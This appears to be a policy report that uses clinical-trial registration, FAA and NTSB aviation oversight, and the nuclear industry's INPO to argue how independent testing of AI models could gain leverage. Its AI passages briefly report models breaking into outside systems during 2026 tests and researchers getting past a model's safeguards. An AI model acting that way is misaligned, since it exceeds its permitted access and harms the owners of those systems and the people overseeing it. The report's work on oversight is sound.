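In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers had to register new trials before enrolling patients, and trials already under way by 13 September 2005. According to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008), drug companies and researchers at first resisted, fearing extra work and harm to competition.

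Researchers cannot know at the start whether a trial will be worth publishing, so under the rule anyone who wants to keep that option has to register. If the trial fails and nobody publishes it, the entry remains. The editors could not have required the results of such a trial, because nobody would have sent them the paper.

Zarin and colleagues, who worked at the registry, counted 13,153 registered trials on 20 May 2005 and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73 percent, or about 2,000 trials a month. Ganguli notes in *A Question of Quality* that universities rushed to register more than anyone else.

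Some of the rise would have happened anyway, since the registry had begun to include international trials in the autumn of 2004. Some of it was a one-time backlog of older trials. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that monthly registrations in a Japanese registry peaked around the deadline and then stayed low for about two and a half years. Worldwide, however, researchers kept registering trials after the initial rush, and the number registered each year grew from 3,294 in 2004 to 23,384 in 2013.

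The journal editors gave researchers a reason to register trials, but they also relied on the registry that the 1997 law had provided, even though that law had achieved little. They accepted only a free, electronic registry run by a non-profit body, and *The ICMJE and URM* notes that ClinicalTrials.gov was the only one that qualified in 2004.

### Fines that nobody has paid

A second law, in 2007, required the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials (the companies, universities and others responsible for them) to post their results on the registry, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. The law let the FDA fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day if they did not. The requirement does not cover some studies in the registry, such as the earliest human drug trials and studies that only observe patients.

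Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (64 percent), including 1,722 (41 percent) by the one-year deadline. Compliance was not improving, and DeVito and colleagues thought a lack of enforcement was the likely reason.

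The FDA starts with a warning letter, called a pre-notice. If that fails, it can send a formal notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act before the FDA can fine it. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reported that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties still showed no fine for any of the eight. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to impose fines, the agency agreed to publish its warnings but refused to promise fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

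In March 2026 the agency took a milder step on a larger scale, sending reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). Its own review had found results missing for 29.6 percent of the trials it thought very likely to be covered by the law. This figure may not be comparable with the 36 percent in DeVito's study. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not say which years it had examined. In October the agency sent two more formal notices, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

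A rough calculation shows how little a large fine means when it is so unlikely. Suppose, generously, that each of the first eight notices had led to a full year of maximum fines, or $3.65 million. Spread over the 3,000 trials in the reminders, that is

8 × $3.65m / 3,000 = about $9,700 per trial,

which is less than the maximum fine for a single day.

Reminders may still help. Till Bruckner, a scientist at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, says in The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* that some results go unreported because they are overlooked. DeVito says in the same article that letting people know may frighten enough of them into reporting. That should work on a university that has forgotten a trial, but it is less likely to work on a company whose results would hurt its sales. Bruckner notes that publicly traded companies have a reason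 to hide such results.

The 2007 law seems to have worked much better where sponsors needed something else from the FDA. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examines the trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had registered 64 percent of the trials that predated the law's requirements and posted results for 10 percent. They had registered and posted results for all 41 trials the law covered. A company probably does not want to break a rule the FDA enforces while the FDA is reviewing its application. But 35 of the 41 trials had positive results, so these companies also had less to hide than most.

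### Did the antidepressant record improve?

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four newer drugs. The FDA had judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive, about the same share as before. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' average effect half as much as they had the older drugs'.

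Of the 30 trials on their list, six never reached a journal, and none of those six has a registry number. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in a journal, although two of them appeared together in a misleading form. The numbers are small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so one company's habits could explain most of the pattern. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a public registry entry makes a trial harder to hide.

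Turner and colleagues think the journals' policy and the 2007 law played a major part in the improvement, but they add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have led to much of it anyway. They fault the FDA for leaving more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected, and journal editors because many journals that officially require registration still publish trials registered late or not at all.

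### Why researchers obeyed the editors

The journals and the 2007 law required different things, so comparing them doesn't show that a gatekeeper works better than a law. Registering a trial means filling in a form before anyone knows the outcome, while posting results takes longer and the results may be embarrassing. It is fairer to compare the journals with the 1997 law, because both required registration in the same database. The editors had no legal power, but they got more trials registered in five months than that law, which carried no fines, had in several years.

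The editors could do this because researchers needed to publish. Universities led the rush to register in 2005, when their staff's careers were at stake. Yet DeVito's study found that universities, hospitals and governments broke the law on reporting results far more often than companies did, and that trials sponsored by the US government itself were the least likely to report on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020). Universities may also lack the staff that companies have for this work. But it is hard to argue that they respect rules more or less than companies do, because they responded to the editors, who controlled publication, and were slow to respond to a regulator they seldom dealt with.

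The editors also acted together, so a researcher could not easily take an unregistered trial to another journal of the same standing. Refusing a paper did them little harm, because they had plenty of others to print. The American Medical Association's journal, by contrast, had lost income each time it turned away a drug advertisement.

### Who could refuse an AI developer?

Registration itself would suit AI testing. A developer can currently decide what to put in a system card after seeing the results. OpenAI's launch document for GPT-6 Astra left out an unfavourable comparison with earlier models that UK AISI later published. Under registration, a developer would state beforehand which dangers it will test for, how, and what result would count as alarming. The test questions could stay secret. CAISSI or UK AISI could run the registry without new powers, but developers might ignore it, as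 many researchers ignored ClinicalTrials.gov before 2005. Journals could do little about that, because a developer can launch a model on its own website without an editor's approval.

Government buyers, insurers and cloud providers are better candidates for gatekeeper. So far, none is publicly known to refuse to do business with a frontier developer because its model lacks independent testing or did poorly in it.

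Cloud providers control the computing power that developers need most, and only a few providers are large. But Google and Microsoft also build their own models, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. A provider that cut off a developer would lose a big customer, damage its own investment or shut out a competitor, and shutting out a competitor could bring an antitrust case. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards in June 2026, Amazon's chief executive took the matter to the treasury secretary.

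Insurers, which have had some influence over safety in nuclear power, could charge more for an untested model or decline to cover it. That matters only if the developer needs insurance, and a rich company can cover its own losses unless a law or its customers require a policy. An insurer would also struggle to price a kind of disaster that has not yet happened, and it would care only about harm that a court might make the developer pay for.

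Government buyers come closest to the gatekeeping role that journal editors played, since the American testing centre has already agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for purchase. But a buyer can want the wrong thing, as when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk over its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued to overturn the designation rather than give way, which suggests that one customer, even a very large one, has limited influence over a developer with many others. Several governments acting together, perhaps with large banks and hospitals, would be harder to refuse. They could start as modestly as the editors did, by asking for a registration number with every bid, which a purchasing clerk could check without knowing anything about AI.

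## Aviation: a regulator that delegated its review, and an investigator that cannot give orders

Two American agencies work to keep airliners safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft and can ground one that is already flying, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can only recommend changes. Despite its much greater formal powers, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 without understanding software that later contributed to two crashes. The NTSB has persuaded airlines, manufacturers and the FAA itself to make thousands of changes.

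### How delegation works

The FAA must approve a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. The agency has never had enough engineers to do all of its review itself, so Congress lets it delegate. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of them employed by the manufacturers, to run tests and inspections on its behalf. These engineers dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

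In 2005 the FAA set up a programme for delegating review to whole companies. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing chose and managed a unit of about 1,500 "authorised representatives", who acted for the FAA but were paid by Boeing. Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's engineers, so the agency had far fewer questions to answer. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old one, people knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system lacked that check.

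Aviation authorities around the world delegate because the engineers who designed a wing know it better than any official does. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so heavy delegation coincided with an excellent safety record, at least for a while.

The FAA was supposed to delegate the familiar, low-risk parts of a design and keep the novel or critical parts for itself. For the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks (about a third) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent). A review team that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that the agency had at first kept responsibility for some of the safety documents for the new flight-control software, then delegated it to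 Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, six of them senior, or about one engineer for every 60 Boeing representatives.

### Software that pushed the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could force the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

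Boeing had a financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for the plane's pilots. Southwest had ordered 200 of the planes, with options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and training. One of the authorised representatives approved of the plan.

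In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Within hours the company asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The office agreed, unaware of the redesign. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not hear of the redesign either, because it had delegated the certification of MCAS and Boeing did not update the paperwork. Test pilots in a third FAA office knew, since the change affected their test flights, but they did not tell the other two offices.

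Boeing therefore had not hidden the redesign from the whole FAA. The agency had the information and the power to act on it, but in different offices. This kind of failure is probably more common than concealment. A government that divides AI review among several offices, as the White House reportedly plans to, could easily repeat it.

### What four representatives knew

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he found the condition "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, at least four authorised representatives knew of the result, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required them to. In 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received false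 sensor data, as happened in both crashes. Colleagues explained away these concerns, which also did not reach the FAA.

Four informed people ought to be a good safeguard. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each had a 30 percent chance of telling the agency, regardless of what the others did. The chance that at least one would tell it is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 percent.

But the four did not decide independently in this sense, because they had the same employer and the same narrow idea of what they had to report. Whatever kept one of them quiet probably kept the others quiet too, so one engineer with a different employer might have been a better safeguard than all four. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

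The FAA also came under pressure. Its senior managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

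### Two crashes in five months

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a similar failure, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

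On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Delegation does not excuse the FAA for leaving the plane in service in the months between the crashes, because by then the decision to ground it was entirely the FAA's.

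The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report using about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and attributed the agency's weak oversight to regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is stronger here than it was over aducanumab, because FAA managers repeatedly sided with Boeing against their own specialists and Boeing's records show it trying to avoid closer scrutiny. But capture does not explain everything the staff found, since three FAA offices did not talk to each other and would have missed things even if Boeing had been scrupulous.

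The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is in a way more worrying than a broken rule, because another manufacturer could have followed the same process and had a similar flaw approved. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule for adding new technology to old designs. The MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

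The FAA's power to fine had not done much good either. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, which it settled for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company failed to improve. These sums were small compared with Boeing's gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion in 2018.

### The 2020 law and delegation today

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA has to approve the individuals who act for it inside a company, and they must be able to speak directly to the FAA's engineers. Managers who interfere with them can face penalties. The agency also has to review critical new features itself before it delegates work on them. Two months later, Peter DeFazio,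 the chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, pressed the FAA to carry out the act without delay (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

So Congress kept delegation and tried to repair the flow of information. That was probably sensible, since the FAA could not have hired 1,500 aircraft engineers, and the act addresses what went wrong over MCAS quite precisely. Making employees willing to speak up is harder to do by law. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had restructured its unit, which made retaliation against representatives harder but still possible.

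After the crashes, the FAA also took back from Boeing the more routine task of issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished plane needs. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that inspectors found comparable production quality whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing them for all new planes of both types. It had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

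Alternating the weeks was a good idea because, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, it let the regulator compare a company's checks with its own before deciding how far to trust them. It was a weaker test than Gujarat's, since Boeing presumably knew whose week it was. It also tested only production. MCAS was part of the approved design, so even a MAX built perfectly to that design in 2018 had the flaw, and comparing finished planes would not have revealed it.

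### Subpoenas, publication and a reply within 90 days

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress separated it from the department under a 1974 law, reasoning that an accident investigator may have to blame the regulator. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 in Boston, and the FAA grounded American 787s after another battery failure in Japan. In its report the next year, the NTSB criticised the FAA for missing the design fault when it certified the plane, a criticism that an investigator inside the department would have found harder to make.

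The NTSB has no authority to regulate, fund or operate any form of transport. It cannot ground a plane or fine an airline for ignoring its advice. But the U.S. Code gives it one enforcement power that AI testers lack, the power to subpoena witnesses and evidence.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* also requires the secretary of transportation to reply to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The board must publish each recommendation and reply in a free online database. The secretary must also report to Congress every year on unfinished and rejected recommendations about airlines, and explain any missed deadlines.

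The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 32-year-old internal procedure for handling NTSB recommendations in July. Its agencies must answer urgent recommendations within 30 days, meet the NTSB at least once a quarter, and tell the department's leaders about serious disagreements. The new order is slightly softer than the statute because it calls for officials who will not adopt a recommendation to "identify barriers", while the statute refers explicitly to refusal.

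The department must reply but does not have to agree, and the duty to reply does not cover airlines or manufacturers. The duty still makes a recommendation awkward to ignore, because if a plane crashes after the FAA rejected advice that might have saved it, the agency's reasons are already on the public record. Neither a government nor a developer has a comparable duty to answer UK AISI or CAISI. White House officials could also tell CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, but they could not lawfully stop the NTSB from publishing its recommendations without an act of Congress.

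The board is less protected from politics in other ways. The president appoints its five members with Senate approval and, by law, may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Donald Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

### Inviting the manufacturer in

The NTSB has about 400 employees, too few to include an expert on every engine and cockpit display, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". For an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA, so companies that may be at fault help gather the evidence.

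The board limits the parties' role. It alone decides who may take part, and nobody can appeal. According to the NTSB, the parties take a direct part only in finding facts, and the board does its own analysis afterwards. The parties may submit proposed conclusions. According to a presentation published by the National Academies, these go into the public file, and the public may also submit its own. The parties must share information with one another and let the board handle the press. Their representatives may not be lawyers or act for insurers or people claiming damages.

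Defenders also argue that the parties' conflicts of interest produce balanced findings (Salon, 1999). An airline would rather blame the manufacturer, which would rather blame the maintenance crew or the pilots, whose union will object. Each party knows enough to notice when another leaves something out. Critics replied that the board did not press companies hard enough for information that might implicate them.

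The system works badly when only one party has the evidence. In 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA flight 800 exploded off New York, killing 230 people, and investigators suspected fuel vapour in the centre tank. Boeing told the board that it had no studies that would prove or disprove this. The company had in fact studied vapour in the same tank on military 747s, but this emerged only later, and no airline or union could have known that the study was missing.

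The board's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to review the party system. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the system works well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that may damage an investigation or appear to damage it, and recommended strengthening it. It also argued that poor training, equipment and control of information seriously threatened the board's ability to lead. This qualification matters because an investigator who understands less than the parties do cannot tell when they are steering him.

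The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted concerns that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the wording of findings, and that the board still relied heavily on experts with a stake in the outcome. Some specialists wanted it to use government laboratories and universities instead. The Federation of American Scientists now proposes a similar approach for AI.

The NTSB can at least punish a party to an investigation that breaks its rules. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and that June Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission. The board cut off Boeing's access to its investigative information and barred the company from questioning witnesses at the public hearing. The board could do this because it could still subpoena whatever it needed from Boeing. An AI tester without that power would probably lose its own access if it fell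 out with a developer.

Company involvement in AI testing somewhat resembles the party system, but UK AISI usually examines a model with only its developer present. This is worse in one respect, because nobody there has both the knowledge and a motive to contradict the developer. A rival laboratory would have both, as Amazon's researchers showed when they got past Fable's safeguards, but it would also have a motive to exaggerate.

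### Four recommendations in five

The NTSB cannot give orders. It has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count the recipients have acted favourably on roughly 80 percent. This is strong evidence that review can change what companies and regulators do, even without a power to punish.

The figure still needs careful interpretation, because the board decides which responses count as acceptable and has a reason to recommend things that recipients might do. A request to reword a manual counts the same as a request to redesign a fuel tank. Some recipients would have made the change anyway after a fatal accident. The FAA can also order airlines to adopt many of the recommendations, and an airline may comply early to avoid a stricter rule later, so part of the board's success is probably due to the regulator.

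The National Academies observed that during the long wait for a final finding, the NTSB, the FAA and the parties often disagree about what to fix. They considered this disagreement healthy when it tests opinions, but harmful when someone tries to win by shaping public opinion.

The NTSB can make recommendations before an investigation ends. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two MAX crashes, but the NTSB took part because the plane was American. In September 2019, before either country had finished its report, the NTSB asked the FAA to reconsider its assumptions about how pilots respond when several alarms go off at once. Boeing's representatives had known for years that one of the company's test pilots had not reacted as those assumptions required.

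### Train control

The NTSB also investigates railway accidents, and its greatest frustration came from those in which a driver missed a signal. After two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969, killing four people, the board began to urge railways to install systems that would automatically stop a train in such cases. Later versions became known as positive train control. The board included train control in its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990.

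Some railways adopted the technology on some lines, but no general rule required it. The board kept investigating collisions and derailments that it thought the technology would have prevented, and eventually counted more than 150 since Darien, with about 300 deaths.

The railways and their regulator had a serious objection to the cost. The Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in 2004 that the safety benefits did not justify it. When the agency later wrote the rule that Congress demanded, it estimated costs of around $10 billion over 20 years and safety benefits of less than $1 billion. A regulator usually has to weigh a recommendation against other uses of the money, but the NTSB does not. Reasonable officials could therefore accept the board's findings and still reject its recommendations.

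On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train. The driver had been sending text messages. Twenty-five people died and more than 100 were injured. Five weeks later the president signed a law requiring train control on the main passenger lines and on those carrying the most dangerous chemicals. Congress gave the railways until the end of 2015, then extended the deadline. They finished in December 2020, 51 years after the Darien collision.

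Congress acted only after people had died, as it had with drugs in 1938 and 1962. The board's decades of reports helped, because legislators could hardly have written such a law in weeks if nobody had already worked out the remedy. But the reports alone had not made the railways pay for it. The board's 80 percent adoption rate does not reflect such delays, because the board counts a recommendation as adopted however long it takes.

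### Reviewing before the harm

| Body | How it gets evidence | What it can order | Who must answer its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | The manufacturer must show that its design complies | Changes to a design, or the grounding of a fleet | The manufacturer |
| NTSB | Subpoena, and parties who want to take part | Nothing beyond the production of evidence | The secretary of transportation, in public |
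| UK AISI and CAISSI | Agreements with developers | Nothing | Nobody |

The FAA's experience suggests that the power to block AI models would not be enough. The agency could have refused to certify the MAX before March 2017, but the officials who could refuse did not know what they were approving. A new AI licensing office would start with far fewer experts than the developers have, and would soon be tempted to let the developers' staff do the tests. If it did, the 2020 act would be a reasonable model, especially its disclosure duties and its protection for employees who speak to the regulator.

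The NTSB's experience is more encouraging for reviewers without powers, but an accident investigator has an advantage over a model reviewer because it starts work after the harm. Nobody disputes that the plane crashed, investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and the public wants to know what happened. The board can take a year or more over its report. UK AISI may have a few days with a model that has not yet hurt anyone, and a developer can always reply that the danger is hypothetical. The board's 80 percent acceptance rate for its recommendations is therefore probably much higher than an AI tester could expect, even with the same right to a public answer.

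That right would still be worth having. A developer that had to explain in writing, before release, why it was rejecting a tester's advice would know that others could read its reasons after an accident. Congress or Parliament could require these written explanations, and publication of the findings once any security flaw was fixed, without giving the reviewer power to stop a release.

AI also now has accidents to investigate. In 2026, models broke into outside systems during tests, and the developers and UK AISI each published accounts of their own failures. After a plane crash, an independent investigator writes the official report, not the airline. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the logs, interviewed the engineers who had raised concerns at OpenAI, and compared the incidents across companies.

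## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry-run review with and without a regulator behind it

The American nuclear and chemical industries each set up their own safety review after a disaster. Nuclear operators created an inspectorate that works beside a federal regulator that can close plants. Chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct, and for more than a decade no outsider had to check whether they followed it. The nuclear scheme probably made reactors safer, while members of the chemical scheme seem to have polluted more than comparable companies outside it. AI companies, which promised in September 2026 to work out common standards, could end up with a scheme like either one.

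### Inspectors on loan

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards but also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The federal commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which was looking for a model that oil companies could copy, gives the best short account of INPO's methods.

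INPO inspected each plant about every two years, according to the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two on their report, and they watched control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Since 2021 INPO has sent smaller teams to well-run plants between full international reviews, as the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* explains. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

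Each plant gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Every November INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. In 2011 about 40 percent were 1s, most of the rest were 2s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. At the dinner afterwards, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

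The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers a plant's owner against costs such as decontamination and lost power, and it charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might lose its cover. No utility had left when the Oil Spill Commission reported. INPO can also suspend a member, but its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) noted that INPO had never needed to.

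INPO is not independent by the usual tests. The utilities pay its budget of about $110 million, 11 times what Congress appropriates for the American AI testing centre, and their executives fill its board. But a utility cannot choose a more lenient inspector, and its dues depend on how many plants and reactors it has, not on what the inspectors find. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power. It matches industry salaries, so its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect.

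The public never sees INPO's grades. INPO argues that publishing them would make utilities defensive and less candid, which is plausible, since plant managers will speak more carefully if they expect to be quoted in a newspaper. But GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. People living near the plants might not have known about problems that the operators had been warned about.

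Federal officials have more access to INPO's findings. The GAO found that NRC inspectors were required to read INPO's reports on the plants they inspected, though they could not keep copies. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

### Why utilities police each other

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over 100 interviews, gives the standard explanation of why industry-run review worked in nuclear power. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had kept largely to itself. The accident persuaded executives that a meltdown at any plant could end the whole industry, so each utility had a stake in how carefully the others ran their plants. Rees also stresses that the NRC could shut down a plant that ignored its peers.

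Some invented figures show how a shared fate can produce discipline. Suppose that a serious accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion, and would cost each of 25 other utilities $200 million through stricter rules and lost public trust. A repair costs $30 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. To the owner, the repair is worth

0.01 × $2,000m = $20m,

so the owner would rather not make it. To the other utilities together it is worth

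0.01 × 25 × $200m = $50m.

The industry as a whole therefore gains $70 million from a repair that costs $30 million. But each of the other utilities gains only $2 million, which is hardly enough to justify confronting a peer. An institute that they all pay for can press the plant's owner on their behalf. If the repair cost $80 million, however, the industry as a whole would prefer to skip it, no matter how many people lived near the plant. Because an accident at one plant hurts every utility, the companies take account of harm to one another, but a regulator is still needed to protect the public.

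Plants did improve. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 percent, most plants had none of these shutdowns, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and INPO executive Jeff Place gives the utilities most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). But Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites MIT research from 1998 that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work. Camacho also quotes Place's estimate that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of what INPO asks for therefore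 saves utilities money, which makes its job easier than that of most safety reviewers.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation owes a lot to Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported "clear evidence of declining performance" there, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMI-Alert. A year later they found that performance was still getting worse. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chairman that standards were unacceptably low and would not improve until the chairman himself accepted the need for change. The utility reorganised its management but later admitted that this had not worked.

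On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. On one occasion a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had dozed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. A week after receiving the report, the NRC ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes it as a response to the report about sleeping operators.

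INPO's criticism had more effect after the NRC closed Peach Bottom. In January 1988 Pate attacked Philadelphia Electric's plan for reopening because it left the same ineffective managers in charge. He called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The utility's president resigned within weeks, and its chairman retired in April. The NRC let the plant reopen two years after closing it. By August 1988 the closure had cost the utility more than $90 million, about 70 times the record fine the NRC proposed that month.

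INPO had made the right diagnosis early. In June 1986 the NRC's annual review still described the operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety, although the agency also fined the utility that month. But INPO's warnings changed little for more than two years. Philadelphia Electric's managers lost their jobs over INPO's opinion of them only when the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant. Peach Bottom is usually described as a success for self-regulation, and it was one, but it depended on the NRC's power to keep the plant closed as well as on INPO's diagnosis.

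### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking coolant had corroded through more than six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, still held in the pressure. *Lessons-Learned From Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's report, notes that the workers found the hole by chance. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

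NRC inspectors later concluded that evidence of the corrosion had existed since at least 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had rules for cleaning and inspecting for leaks but did not apply them effectively, according to Dyer (2002), an NRC regional administrator.

The NRC also had a chance to find the hole. In 2001 its staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down by the end of the year and check for cracked nozzles. FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and let the reactor run until February 2002, according to the campaign group NIRS. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million.

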